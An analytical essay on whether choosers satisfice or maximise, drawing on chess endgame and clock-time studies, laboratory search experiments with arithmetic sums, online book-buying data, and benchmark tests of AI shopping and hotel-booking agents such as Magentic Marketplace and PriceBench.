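The chess data rule out a maximiser who takes noisy scores at face value, gives all winning moves the same average score, and is as likely to consider a complex move as a simple one. This includes the usual way of adding noise to a maximising model. The data don't rule out random utility models in general, because these can give complex moves a lower average utility, and a maximiser might do that for several reasons.

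Winning moves are equally valuable only under perfect play. After choosing a winning move, players on Lichess won 74 per cent of the time, drew 20 per cent and lost 5 per cent. A player who expects to go wrong somewhere in a 47-move mate has good reason to prefer a mate in 19, even after correctly recognising both as wins. That player is maximising their real chance of winning, but if one winning move required a longer mate, they would still choose the other winning moves more often.

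Salant and Spenkuch consider a related objection, that players may simply like to win quickly. They reply that the effect persists when every winning move is at least fifty moves from mate, where players can hardly tell which win is fastest. They also reply that among winning moves of equal depth, the wider ones lead to shorter games, because an opponent with more replies has more chances to pick a poor one. A player in a hurry should therefore favour wide moves, but players avoid them. These replies are good answers to the objection about speed, but they are less effective against a plain dislike of complicated positions, which would steer a maximiser away from both deep and wide moves.

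Bossaerts reviews two decades of research in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* and concludes that people do not simply avoid computationally hard problems, which is some evidence against complexity aversion as a general explanation. But people choosing between moves in a few seconds could still be mildly averse to complexity, and a mild aversion may be enough for a maximising model to fit the signs of these estimates.

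A maximiser might also discount estimates that it doesn't trust. In the example of ten equally good options, each has a true value of 1. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 2 for the complex option and 0.1 for each of the nine simple ones. The maximiser's prior for each option's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it uses Bayes' rule to combine this prior with its estimate. It then moves 99 per cent of the way from 0 to its estimate for a simple option, but only 20 per cent of the way for the complex one, so a simple option scores 0.99 on average and the complex one 0.2. This maximiser chooses the complex option about 1 per cent of the time, while one that accepts the estimates at face value chooses it 47 per cent of the time.

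Salant and Spenkuch say their framework allows for several ways of evaluating options, including Bayesian updating. But their theorem assumes that the average score depends only on value, which is not true of a maximiser who discounts estimates of complex options more heavily. The working paper is more explicit, and covers Bayesian maximisers only if their final beliefs rank the moves in the same order as their raw estimates. Discounting also explains the results for losing moves, because it raises the scores of complex bad moves. Such discounting seems to be the most serious rival to satisficing, since a player needs only a rough sense of which judgements are unreliable.

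Complexity may also affect which moves a player notices. Chess players commonly learn to look for checks first, and a check leaves the opponent few legal replies, so moves that allow few replies may stand out. Suppose a player notices only some of the moves, more often the simple ones, and takes the best of those. If one winning move were made more complex, the player would overlook it more often and take another. The satisficing model needs a similar restriction on the search order, because without one it would fit any choice frequencies.

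The test also doesn't cover a player who decides how much attention to give each move, for much the same reason. In the model, a move's complexity alone determines how noisy its score is. But this player might glance at the complicated moves, dismiss them, and study the simpler ones closely before picking the best. If the player instead stops at the first clear win, they are satisficing by the definition used here, even if they have worked out that further search isn't worth the time.

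### Using the test elsewhere

Salant and Spenkuch name three conditions for using the test outside chess:

- The observer can see the choices and the menus.
- The observer can rank the options by their value to the chooser.
- The observer can measure the complexity of each option, at least roughly.

They also recommend checking by experiment that any proposed measure of complexity leads to errors. For contracts, they suggest counting the conditional clauses, which software can extract from the text.

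The second condition is the hardest to meet. An insurer can count the clauses in its policies, but it seldom knows which policy is best for a particular customer, or whether two policies are equally good. The menu must also include at least two good options, and the complexity of one must vary while the others stay the same. Otherwise the observer can see only how often people choose the complex option, and that could fall under either maximising or satisficing.

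An experimenter who writes the options, for people or for an AI system, can avoid some of the difficulties of chess. Caplin and colleagues' sums of money, written as arithmetic, would work well. The menu could contain several sums worth $10 and a few worth $3, and the experimenter could pick one of the $10 sums at random and make its arithmetic longer. The longer sum still pays $10, and choosing it doesn't leave the chooser with a difficult endgame to play.

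The experimenter could also ask people to estimate each sum separately. If their estimates of the long $10 sums were more variable than those of the short ones but still averaged $10, discounting would be a less likely explanation. So that people notice every option, the experimenter could make them open each one briefly before choosing. People might still dislike long sums. To test this, the experimenter could offer a direct choice between a long sum and a short one, with both answers printed beside them, and see whether people still avoided the long one.

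## Is a stopping threshold a fixed rule or the best response to search costs?

A shopper who buys the first good-enough book may be following a habit, or may have weighed the time needed to examine another book against the chance of finding a better one. Either way, the shopper is a satisficer by the definition used here, so evidence of a threshold isn't evidence against optimisation. The two cases differ when search costs change. A shopper in a hurry should settle for a worse book if they weigh costs, but keep the same threshold if they follow a fixed rule.

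### The best threshold

Suppose a person examines options one at a time, at a cost of k each, and can always go back to the best one so far. The person knows how values are distributed but learns the value of a particular option only by examining it. If the best option so far is worth x, another look brings a gain only when the next option's value, z, is higher. The expected gain is therefore

G(x) = E[max(z − x, 0)],

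which falls as x rises. The best threshold, u\*, is the value at which the expected gain from one more look equals its cost, so G(u\*) = k.

If x is below u\*, looking once more and then stopping is better on average than stopping now. If x is above u\*, the expected gain from another look is below k. Planning several more looks doesn't help in that case, because the best option so far can only improve, which keeps the expected gain from each later look below k.

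Suppose the values have an exponential distribution with a mean of $4, in which small prizes are common and large ones rare. The chance that an option is worth more than x is e^(−x/4), and the options that exceed x do so by $4 on average. This gives G(x) = 4e^(−x/4), and setting it equal to k gives

u\* = 4 ln(4/k).

At a search cost of 40 cents per option, the best threshold is $9.2, which one option in ten reaches. At 20 cents, the best threshold is $12.0, which one in twenty reaches.

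The number of options on the menu doesn't appear in the formula because the expected gain from examining the next option is the same whether one option or thirty remain. A larger menu only makes the person less likely to run out of options before finding one that meets the threshold. With a threshold of $9.2, the chance that no option meets it is 35 per cent for a menu of ten and 1.5 per cent for a menu of forty.

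All this assumes that the person knows the distribution. Someone who has to learn it while searching may sensibly lower the threshold after a run of poor options, much as Simon expected.

### Sums of money on a screen

Caplin and colleagues designed their experiments to meet these conditions. Participants chose from menus of 10, 20 or 40 options. As in earlier sections, each option was a sum of money written out as arithmetic, with either three or seven additions and subtractions. The values came from the exponential distribution in the example, with none above $35, and participants saw a graph of the distribution beforehand.

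In the standard version, 22 students at New York University made 657 choices with no time limit, and only their final selections counted. They missed the best option in 38 per cent of rounds. On average they gave up $3.12 a round, or 17 per cent of what they could have had.

In another version, 76 students faced 1,066 menus and had up to two minutes for each. The computer picked a moment at random, usually in the first minute, and paid them for the option they had selected at that moment. The changes in selection therefore record their provisional choices.

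| Options on the menu | Operations in each sum | Missed the best, standard version | Missed the best, random-moment version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% |

These failures alone don't show that people stopped early. They might have examined everything and added up badly.

### What the provisional choices reveal

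If people work out each sum correctly before moving on, and keep the best one selected, they should never switch to a sum worth less. In the random-moment version, participants made such a switch in only 10 per cent of rounds. Caplin and colleagues also compared each person's switches with 1,000 simulated records of random switching. Of the 76 participants, 68 were more consistent with one-at-a-time search than 95 per cent of their simulations.

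A maximiser who examines every sum in turn would do equally well on this test, so the case for satisficing depends on when people stopped. Caplin and colleagues counted a person as continuing if they later switched to another option, and as stopping if they submitted an option that wasn't the best on the menu. They left out people who submitted the best option, since those people might have kept looking and found nothing better.

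To estimate the thresholds, Caplin and colleagues assumed that the 68 consistent searchers all had the same threshold for a given kind of menu, but that it wobbled by about a dollar from one decision to the next. The probability of stopping with an option worth v is then Φ(v − u\*). They estimated these thresholds for the random-moment version:

| Options on the menu | Three operations | Seven operations |
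|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

People followed the estimated threshold, continuing below it and stopping above it, in 82 to 90 per cent of decisions about the simple sums and 78 to 81 per cent about the complex ones. Someone who stopped or continued at random would match it half the time. The fit varied between people, and six of the 68 did worse than chance.

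Caplin and colleagues then fitted the rival model, in which people examine every option but make arithmetic errors. For menus of 40 complex sums, the model required errors with a standard deviation of $7.25, although the average option was worth only $4. Even with such large errors, simulated choosers missed the best option 44 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for participants. They also switched to worse options more often than participants did. Arithmetic errors may have contributed to participants' failures, but this model of those errors can't account for them.

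*Enhanced Choice Experiments* (Caplin and Dean, 2010) explains that provisional choices can refute satisficing even when the observer doesn't know the options' values. Suppose a person offered {a, b} selects a and then switches to b. The switch shows that b is better and that a is below the threshold, since the person would otherwise have stopped at a. If the same person selects a from {a, b, c} and keeps it, they can't be a satisficer with a fixed threshold, because such a person would have kept searching after a and found b. The final choices alone couldn't refute satisficing, because the person might have searched the two menus in different orders.

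### Do the thresholds follow the costs?

Caplin and colleagues also worked out what an optimal searcher would do in each version. Let κ be the cost of searching for one period and q the chance of finishing a sum in that period. The average cost of evaluating an option is then κ/q. In the random-moment version, further search is worthwhile only if the computer hasn't already picked the moment that counts. If J(t) is the probability that search from time t onwards can still affect the payment, the best threshold at time t solves

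G(u\*) = κ / (q J(t)).

In the standard version J(t) is always 1, so the threshold is constant.

Some of the evidence fits this model well. Longer sums take more work, so an optimal searcher should accept less when the sums are complex, and the estimated thresholds in the random-moment version are lower for complex sums at every menu size. In a separate experiment with 21 students, Caplin and colleagues mixed sums of one to nine operations on the same menu and told participants that a sum's length was unrelated to its value. An optimal searcher would then start with the short sums, which offer the same prospects for less effort. Eleven of the students tended to go from simple to complex, although most of them also tended to go from the top of the screen to the bottom.

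The effect of menu size doesn't fit. The best threshold shouldn't depend on the number of options, but as the menu grew from 10 to 40, the estimated threshold rose by $6.00 for simple sums and $4.48 for complex ones. The thresholds in the standard version also rose overall. For someone who values every dollar equally, the formula for u\* also works in reverse, giving the cost per option, k = 4e^(−u\*/4), at which each threshold would be optimal:

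| Options on the menu | Threshold, simple sums | Cost that would justify it | Threshold, complex sums | Cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.05 | 32 cents | $8.41 | 49 cents |
| 20 | $11.73 | 21 cents | $8.39 | 49 cents |
| 40 | $16.38 | 7 cents | $10.39 | 30 cents |

The thresholds would be optimal only if the cost of evaluating a simple sum on a menu of 40 were less than a quarter of the cost on a menu of 10. Nothing in the experiment made the sums easier on a longer menu.

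Caplin and colleagues suggest that people bring a habit from everyday life of examining more of a large selection, which helps them find out what is available. In the laboratory they already knew the distribution, so they no longer needed to do this, but they may have kept to the habit anyway.

Some of the rise could also come from pooling people with different thresholds. Someone who holds out for $16 visibly passes over a $13 option only if a better one turns up later. On average, 40 options include about 1.6 worth more than $13, but ten options include only 0.4. Small menus therefore give people with high thresholds few chances to reveal them. The estimate also leaves out any decision in which they submit the best option on the menu. Estimating each person's threshold separately would show how much of the rise is real.

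### A threshold that should have fallen

The random-moment version is another test, because the reward for further search shrinks as the two minutes pass. If the distribution of payment moments that Caplin and colleagues used covers the full 120 seconds, J is about 0.53 after 30 seconds and 0.11 after 60 seconds. An optimal searcher who starts with a threshold of $12.0 should lower it to $9.5 after 30 seconds and $3.1 after 60 seconds. A decline that large should be visible even in noisy data.

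Caplin and colleagues studied the stopping threshold by comparing options that people kept with options that they held while still searching. Suppose a person stops with x after 20 seconds, but on another occasion holds y after 40 seconds and keeps searching. If the threshold is fixed, x must be above it and y below it, so x must be worth more than y. The same is true if the threshold declines over time, because y is then below a threshold that is lower than the one x met. But if the person stops with x after 40 seconds and keeps searching with y after 20, a fixed threshold still implies that x is worth more, while a declining one does not.

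Since the values are known, the observer can count how often these inferences are wrong. If the threshold declines, the errors should be concentrated among the comparisons that only a fixed threshold supports, so leaving those comparisons out should reduce the error rate. Leaving them out raised it from 24 to 32 per cent, which is, if anything, what a rising threshold would produce.

The optimal searcher's threshold should also be lower from the start in the random-moment version than in the standard one, because further search is less likely to be worthwhile. When Caplin and colleagues estimated thresholds for both versions in the same way, the random-moment threshold was lower for four of the six kinds of menu, but they report that only two of the differences were statistically significant. (The working paper's text reverses the two experiments here, but its table of estimates and introduction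 both give the direction stated above.)

People also chose worse in the random-moment version. Averaged over the six kinds of menu, they missed the best option 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent in the standard version. The two-minute limit accounts for part of this gap. When Caplin and colleagues added the limit to the standard version, with 29 new participants, the failure rate was 39.5 per cent. The remaining difference of about four points suggests that people searched less when search was worth less, even though they didn't become less demanding as time passed.

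People lowered their thresholds when the sums were harder, which a completely fixed rule can't explain. But they didn't adjust for the falling reward, and they responded to menu size, which should have been irrelevant. This looks more like a rule of thumb that people adapt to the task than a calculation of costs and benefits. Two practice rounds and about 40 regular ones may also have been too few for them to learn how quickly the chance of payment falls.

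### Was the chosen item the last one examined?

A record of provisional choices leaves out the options that people examined and rejected. Suppose someone examines eight of the sums, whatever they are worth, and takes the best. The chance that none of the other seven beats the first is 4 per cent if the first is worth $4, and 70 per cent if it is worth $12. This person will therefore seem to continue when holding a poor option and stop when holding a good one, despite having no threshold.

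Caplin and colleagues considered a similar rival explanation, in which people search for a fixed time. They rejected it because people who began with a high-value selection stopped quickly, while those who switched most took longest. But their graphs show only when people switched. Someone who always examines eight options and happens to find the best one first will also make their last switch early, and the graphs won't show that they kept looking.

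A full search record can distinguish a satisficer from someone who decides in advance how many items to examine. In his lecture slides, Dean derives two predictions for a satisficer. The chosen item should be the last one examined, unless the person has examined everything, and the person should be more likely to continue searching when the best item so far is poor. Neither prediction holds for someone who sets the number of items in advance.

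In *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing and Purchasing*, De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest (2012) tested both predictions on people buying books online. Their data came from ComScore, which recorded the browsing of 100,000 internet users in 2002 and about 52,000 in 2004. They grouped 15 online bookshops into four stores and looked at each buyer's visits in the week before a purchase. Since every store sells the same book, buyers search mainly for a low price, and the threshold is the highest price they will accept.

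In 76 per cent of cases the buyer visited only one store, so these cases can't test either prediction. Among buyers who visited more than one, 65 per cent bought from the last store they visited and 35 per cent went back to an earlier one. A satisficer may go back after trying every store, and 55 per cent of those who went back had visited every store they were known to have used before. The other 45 per cent broke the rule, and they made up about 16 per cent of purchases involving several stores, or 4 per cent of all purchases.

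Prices didn't seem to affect whether people kept searching either. De los Santos and colleagues had prices from both Amazon and Barnes & Noble for 2,593 purchases. The first store visited was at least as cheap as the other in 64 per cent of cases where the buyer visited only one, and in 62 per cent where the buyer visited both. If a good price made people stop, the gap should have been larger. The expected effect didn't appear even when the comparison was limited to books whose prices differed by more than 25 per cent. De los Santos and colleagues conclude that people chose a number of stores in advance and bought from the best of those.

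A preference for certain stores could hide a stopping threshold, since a loyal Amazon customer might ignore a lower price elsewhere. De los Santos and colleagues therefore checked whether people were more likely to leave a store when it was charging more than usual for the same book, and found no such effect.

Dean warns that the data have little power to detect an effect of price on the decision to keep searching. The records contain the price each buyer paid, but not the prices the buyer saw and turned down. De los Santos and colleagues filled the gaps with the price from the most recent purchase of the same book at that store, made almost 11 days earlier on average. In the comparison of Amazon and Barnes & Noble, finding the lower price first reduced the chance of visiting the other store by an estimated 0.8 percentage points. The margin of error extends to a reduction of about 3.5 points,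 which would be substantial when only 13 per cent of these buyers visited both. Old or wrong prices would also make a real effect look smaller.

The buyers who went back are evidence against a fixed threshold, but not necessarily against optimal search. A buyer who expects to find a book for $20 may pass over a price of $25, see $28 at the next store, and realise that $25 was a good price. The buyer then has good reason to raise the threshold and go back. Going back can also be optimal if search becomes more costly as it goes on, or if stores differ in known ways. An optimal searcher who can decide after each visit whether to make another would normally consider the prices already found.

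People also go back to earlier options outside bookshops. In a laboratory experiment by Kogut (1990), which De los Santos and colleagues summarise, people accepted an earlier offer about a third of the time, contrary to the optimal policy. They also describe an experiment by Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in which the lowest wage people would accept fell as the search went on, although the standard model predicted a constant one. Caplin and colleagues found no decline in an experiment where the threshold should have fallen. People evidently don't adjust their thresholds as a single simple theory of optimal search would predict.

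*Choice by iterative search* (Masatlioglu and Nakajima, 2013) cites seven experiments as evidence that people use heuristics, rather than optimal search, to decide whether to keep looking. But Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure, and concluded that the participants' stopping rule combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

### The price of a second in chess

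All these studies rely on guesses about search costs. In online chess, the observer can estimate the cost from the game itself. Each player has limited time for the whole game, so a second spent on one move isn't available for later ones. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2023) uses this trade-off to test whether players divide their time optimally.

If chess players use their time optimally, the last second spent on a move should raise the chance of winning, through a better move, by as much as losing that second lowers it. Howard's data cover about 25 million moves from Lichess games in April 2017, with time limits from 15 seconds to 15 minutes per player. For each move, he had the position, a strong chess program's evaluation of it, and the time left on both clocks. From these he estimated the chance of winning and how much it falls when a player has one second less.

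The benefit of an extra second of thought is harder to estimate, because players spend longer on difficult moves and so seem to play worse when they think more. Howard therefore compared moves that the same player made at the same turn and in similarly evaluated positions, but in games with different time limits. Since the time limit doesn't depend on how difficult a move is, he could see how much the extra seconds improved the move.

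In games of 30 seconds, one minute and five minutes, the benefit of another second on a move was about half its cost. Howard estimates that players were spending roughly 40 per cent too long on each move. The result for five-minute games is not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Players spent too long mainly when they had little time left.

How well players used their time depended heavily on skill. Howard divided the players into five groups by rating, and for the top group he couldn't reject the hypothesis that they used their time optimally under any of the time limits. In the fastest games, the weakest players lost three to six times as much by using another second as they gained from it. These players sped up when time was short, but not enough.

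Some further evidence comes from one-minute games on Lichess, where the site beeps and changes the colour of the clock when a player has ten seconds left. Players then moved faster and made larger mistakes, and weaker players reacted more strongly. If they had been thinking for too long, the time they saved was probably worth more than the move quality they lost, although Howard can't rule out that the beep made them rush too much.

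The result for skilled players doesn't rule out mistakes on individual moves, because Howard compares average benefits with average costs. A player who spends too long on some moves and not long enough on others could still appear optimal. His method also gives only upper and lower bounds on the benefit, so it could miss modest departures from the optimum. And since the stronger players also play more, the data don't show whether their results come from talent or practice.

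Howard's test concerns how players use their time, so it doesn't show how they choose among the moves they consider. A player can use time well and still take the first winning move they find. Stopping at that move may be how good players save time, which would make Howard's results compatible with the evidence of satisficing in chess endgames.

Even in chess, time on the clock may not be the only search cost. Howard considers whether mental effort is also unpleasant, but this would make players think too little, and the weaker ones thought too much. Their behaviour could be optimal only if they enjoyed thinking for its own sake. That is plausible for people who play chess for fun, but as Howard points out, they could enjoy thinking about the position after the game, when it uses none of their clock time.

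### When the cost is unknown

Without timing data, an observer can nearly always find a search cost that makes a threshold look optimal. With the exponential distribution used here, every threshold above zero is optimal for some cost between zero and $4. A threshold of $6.36 is optimal at 82 cents per option, and one of $15.54 at 8 cents. If costs can also vary with the menu and over time, even the results that count against optimisation in Caplin and colleagues' experiments can be reconciled with it. People may have found each sum less tiresome on a long list, or the task may have become less tiresome at exactly the rate at which the chance of payment fell. These explanations are not very believable, but they are consistent with the choices.

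Economists who estimate search costs from behaviour usually assume that people search optimally, so their estimates can't be evidence that people do. The estimates also depend on which kind of search the economists assume. De los Santos and colleagues report that Hong and Shum (2006) inferred larger search costs from textbook prices when they assumed that buyers decide after each price whether to continue than when they assumed that buyers decide in advance how many stores to search.

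The observer may also not know how much people learn from each look. Sato and Shirakawa (2024) study this case in *Feasible Search Behavior*, assuming the observer knows how often an optimal searcher examines each option. They show that when all options have the same prospects before search and the same search cost, the data fit every cost from zero up to some maximum.

Suppose there are two options, each equally likely to be worth $10 or nothing, and a person always examines one and goes on to examine the other 80 per cent of the time. By Sato and Shirakawa's formula, each examination could cost up to $1.25. At that maximum, the first examination has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a $10 prize and otherwise leaves the person expecting $3.75 from that option. Examining the other option then offers a 20 per cent chance of gaining another $6.25. This expected gain of $1.25 equals the cost,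 so the person is indifferent between stopping and continuing, and it is optimal to continue whenever the first examination doesn't reveal a prize. If the examinations are less informative, a lower cost can explain the same behaviour.

De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest, in *Search with Learning*, allow for buyers who learn about the distribution of prices as they shop. Their method gives bounds on the search costs that could explain a person's browsing and purchases.

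### Setting the cost

An experimenter can get around the problem by charging a fee for each look and then changing it. This works even if each look also has a hidden cost in time or effort, as long as that cost stays the same. Suppose the values again have a mean of $4, the fee is 20 cents, and a person's threshold is $9.20. If the person is searching optimally, the total cost per look must be 40 cents, so the hidden part is 20 cents. Raising the fee to 60 cents would then bring the total to 80 cents, and the person's threshold should fall to $6.40, whereas a person with a fixed rule would still hold out for $9.20.

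A single search fee can't show whether a threshold is a fixed rule or the best response to search costs, because we can assume whatever hidden cost makes the observed threshold optimal. With two fees, we can infer the hidden cost from the threshold at one fee and use it to test whether the threshold at the other is the best response. A third fee would help check whether the hidden cost is constant. The same procedure could work for an AI system that has to pay for each option it opens.

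Changing the stakes has a similar effect. Suppose the experimenter doubles every prize, tells people about the change, and leaves the total cost of a look at 40 cents. The table compares an optimal searcher with two people who follow fixed rules.

| Chooser | Threshold when the mean is $4 | Share of options accepted | Threshold when the mean is $8 | Share of options accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
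| Optimal searcher | $9.2 | 10% | $24.0 | 5% |
| Always accepts $9.2 or more | $9.2 | 10% | $9.2 | 32% |
| Always accepts the top tenth | $9.2 | 10% | $18.4 | 10% |

All three searchers behave identically at the original stakes. When the prizes double, the person who accepts the top tenth doubles the threshold. An experimenter who checked only whether the threshold rose could easily mistake this for optimal behaviour. The optimal searcher more than doubles it, because the possible gains are twice as large while each look still costs the same.

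The size of the change is therefore as important as its direction. People in Caplin and colleagues' experiments lowered their thresholds for harder sums, as an optimal searcher would, but the experimenters couldn't calculate how large the drop should have been because nobody knew how much people minded the extra arithmetic. They could have done so if the search had carried a fee in dollars instead.

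## What have tests of AI agents found?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that let it act as well as write text. Some agents already shop and make bookings for people, and researchers have started to test how they choose. An experimenter can give the same agent the same menu many times and can start each run with no memory of earlier ones.

When the experimenter puts the whole menu into the prompt, an agent processes all of it before it starts to answer. It can't stop at the first good-enough option, although it can give the later ones no weight. An agent that has to open pages or write to sellers to learn about the options can stop early, and each look takes time and computation.

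### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one. In one version of the market, the customer wants one to three dishes from a Mexican restaurant and one or two amenities, such as live music. In a second version, the businesses are home-improvement contractors. The customer's agent is told to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price, so its job is to maximise.

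The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and three smaller models that anyone can download: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B. One test recorded whether agents accepted the first, second or third proposal to arrive. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a blog post about the same work, gives these shares:

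| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Qwen3-14B accepted none of the proposals. Among the models that did buy, GPT-4.1 had the lowest first-proposal rate, at 60 per cent in the contractor market.

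Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents were "satisficing with the first acceptable offer" rather than comparing options. The figures fit that description, but they would also fit a maximiser if the proposals were equally good. Suppose three restaurants offer the same meal for $12. The customer gains nothing by waiting for the second and third proposals, so a maximiser should accept the first if waiting has any downside. If the prices were $12, $11 and $10 and the proposals arrived in random order, a maximiser would take the first one only a third of the time.

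Bansal and colleagues do not say whether the competing proposals differed in value. They used three identical businesses in a companion test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of the search results. If the proposals also came from identical businesses, choosing the first proposal 100 per cent of the time would show how the agents break ties and would be no evidence against maximising.

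In the companion test, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost equally often from the three places in the search results, which makes it less likely that they simply take whatever is at the top of a list. Qwen3-4B favoured the third place, choosing it 57 per cent of the time for restaurants and 67 per cent for contractors. For the other three models, which proposal arrives first seems to matter more than which business is listed first, as would be expected if the agents often paid before the other proposals arrived. Bansal and colleagues infer from the 100 per cent rates that some agents never waited, but a log of when each proposal arrived and when the agent paid would be better evidence.

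The samples also seem small. Every share in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 purchases per model. Even accepting the first proposal all 15 times is compatible with a true rate of about 82 per cent. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at ten to thirty times, but if Sonnet 4.5 had accepted the third proposal instead of the first in one more purchase, its ratio of first to third proposals would have fallen from 14 to 6.5.

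### Did the agents ignore price?

Other results from the same market suggest that at least some agents did compare prices. Bansal and colleagues measure the customer's gain from a purchase as

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. They then add up the gains of all the customers.

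In one condition, the agents received the three best-matching businesses without having to search. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total and beat a rule that picks at random among the businesses with the right dishes and amenities. An agent that accepted the first suitable offer at any price would only match that rule on average, unless cheaper businesses tended to reply sooner. Microsoft Research reports the same success for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always took the first proposal in the arrival test.

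An agent could do both by asking several businesses about their prices and then requesting a proposal only from the cheapest. The first proposal it received would then be the result of a comparison. Or, since the agent knows the average price of the items, it might accept the first offer below that average, which would be satisficing with a threshold that takes price into account.

Coming close to the highest total is weaker evidence than beating the random rule, because the total depends much more on meeting the requirements than on price. An order that costs $10 on average is worth $20 to the customer. Paying the average price leaves a gain of $10, and finding the same order for $9 raises the gain to $11. An order without the live music loses the whole $10 gain.

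Microsoft Research also sees signs of satisficing in how few businesses most agents contacted. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 still sent only about 5 to 15 messages per customer. But the results include a description of each business, so an agent could have ruled out many without messaging them. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent over 100 messages with 100 results, yet it took the first proposal 87 per cent of the time in the arrival test. The number of businesses an agent contacts is therefore a poor measure of how many offers it compares.

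Longer lists of results made the customers worse off. In the restaurant market, the total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Neither maximising nor satisficing explains such large losses. A maximiser can't do worse when the list grows, and a satisficer who insists on the right dishes and amenities would at least avoid unsuitable orders. Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't offer what the customer wanted, so its losses look more like the result of misjudging the options than of choosing to stop early.

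### Hotels in both orders

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 language models to book a hotel, with every option listed in the prompt. The models came from eight providers and ranged from Qwen3 0.6B, small enough to run on a phone, to GPT-5.4. They also included Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 7B and several models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. All ran at temperature zero, so each gave its most probable answer every time.

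The 3,600 tasks, half with two hotels and half with three, used 179 real hotels in New York City, which had one to five stars and cost between $45 and $1,650 a night. Each model saw every task twice, the second time with the options swapped. Kireyev calculated how often the model chose the hotel that came earlier. In the two-hotel tasks, this rate is exactly 50 per cent for a maximiser with a strict ranking and 100 per cent for a model that always takes the first hotel.

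Five models had rates between 88 and 100 per cent, and Kireyev classes them as position-locked. The other 23 were all below 81 per cent, so any cut-off between 81 and 88 per cent would have picked out the same five as Kireyev's cut-off of 85 per cent.

A satisficer could produce any rate from 50 to 100 per cent, depending on its threshold. When it accepts both hotels in a pair, it takes whichever comes first, just as a position-locked model does. Otherwise it takes the same hotel both times. So if it accepts both hotels in a share s of the pairs, its rate is

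s × 1 + (1 − s) × ½ = (1 + s)/2.

This formula gives the share of pairs in which a satisficer would have to accept both hotels to match each rate. (The formula applies to pairs, while Kireyev's rates also include the tasks with three hotels, so the last column is only a guide.)

| Model | Took the earlier hotel | Pairs in which a satisficer would accept both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0% | 100% |
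| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 99% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 98.5% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 76% |
| Highest of the other 23 | 80.7% | 61% |

Llama 3.2 1B chose the earlier hotel every time, from menus that included both very cheap and very expensive rooms. A satisficer that accepts everything would make the same choices as a model that always picks the earlier option, so the results cannot show which of these it is. The two Llama models at 88.2 per cent passed over the earlier hotel about one time in eight, as a satisficer with low standards would also do.

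The exceptions could distinguish the two explanations. A satisficer would repeatedly pass over the same poor hotels, whatever the alternative, whereas a position-locked model that occasionally slips would pass over good and bad hotels alike. Kireyev has published every model's responses, so other researchers could check this. He also found that when the locked models sampled their answers at random instead of always giving the most probable one, they either stayed locked or made choices that had little to do with the hotels. This is weak evidence against a stable threshold.

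### Could the other 23 be satisficers?

For the remaining models, Kireyev estimated tastes with a logit model, in which the probability of choosing hotel A, listed first, over hotel B is

Pr(A) = σ(c + f(p_A) − f(p_B) + (x_A − x_B)·γ).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and f(p) is the effect of the price. The vector x contains the other features, such as the review score, and γ contains their weights. The constant c is a bonus for being listed first.

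At a typical price of $250, an extra point of review score is worth an estimated $107 a night to GPT-5.4 and $1,071 to Phi-4 Mini. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms costing $247 on average and Phi-4 Mini booked rooms costing $393. Two of the 23 models, Gemma3 1B and Phi-2 2.7B, hardly responded to price.

This is a noisy maximiser that favours the first position, like the one with position constants in the wine experiment. The bonus c is the same for every pair, whereas a satisficer favours the first hotel only when both are acceptable. The estimates show what the models' choices depend on, but not whether the models maximise, because the estimation assumes that they do.

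Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B were roughly indifferent to price up to about $200 a night, but above that the price counted heavily against a hotel. They could be satisficing with a price ceiling, or maximising while treating small savings as unimportant. If it is a ceiling, these models should tend to choose the earlier hotel when both cost less than $200 and are acceptable in other respects, even if the later one is clearly better. The published responses could also settle this.

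PriceBench tasks don't include the guest's preferences, so no booking is plainly a mistake. One task includes a three-star hotel at $148 with a review score of 8.0 and a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2. A sensible guest might choose either. GPT-5.4 chose the cheaper one, and Gemma3 4B chose the more expensive one.

### One right answer, with and without steering

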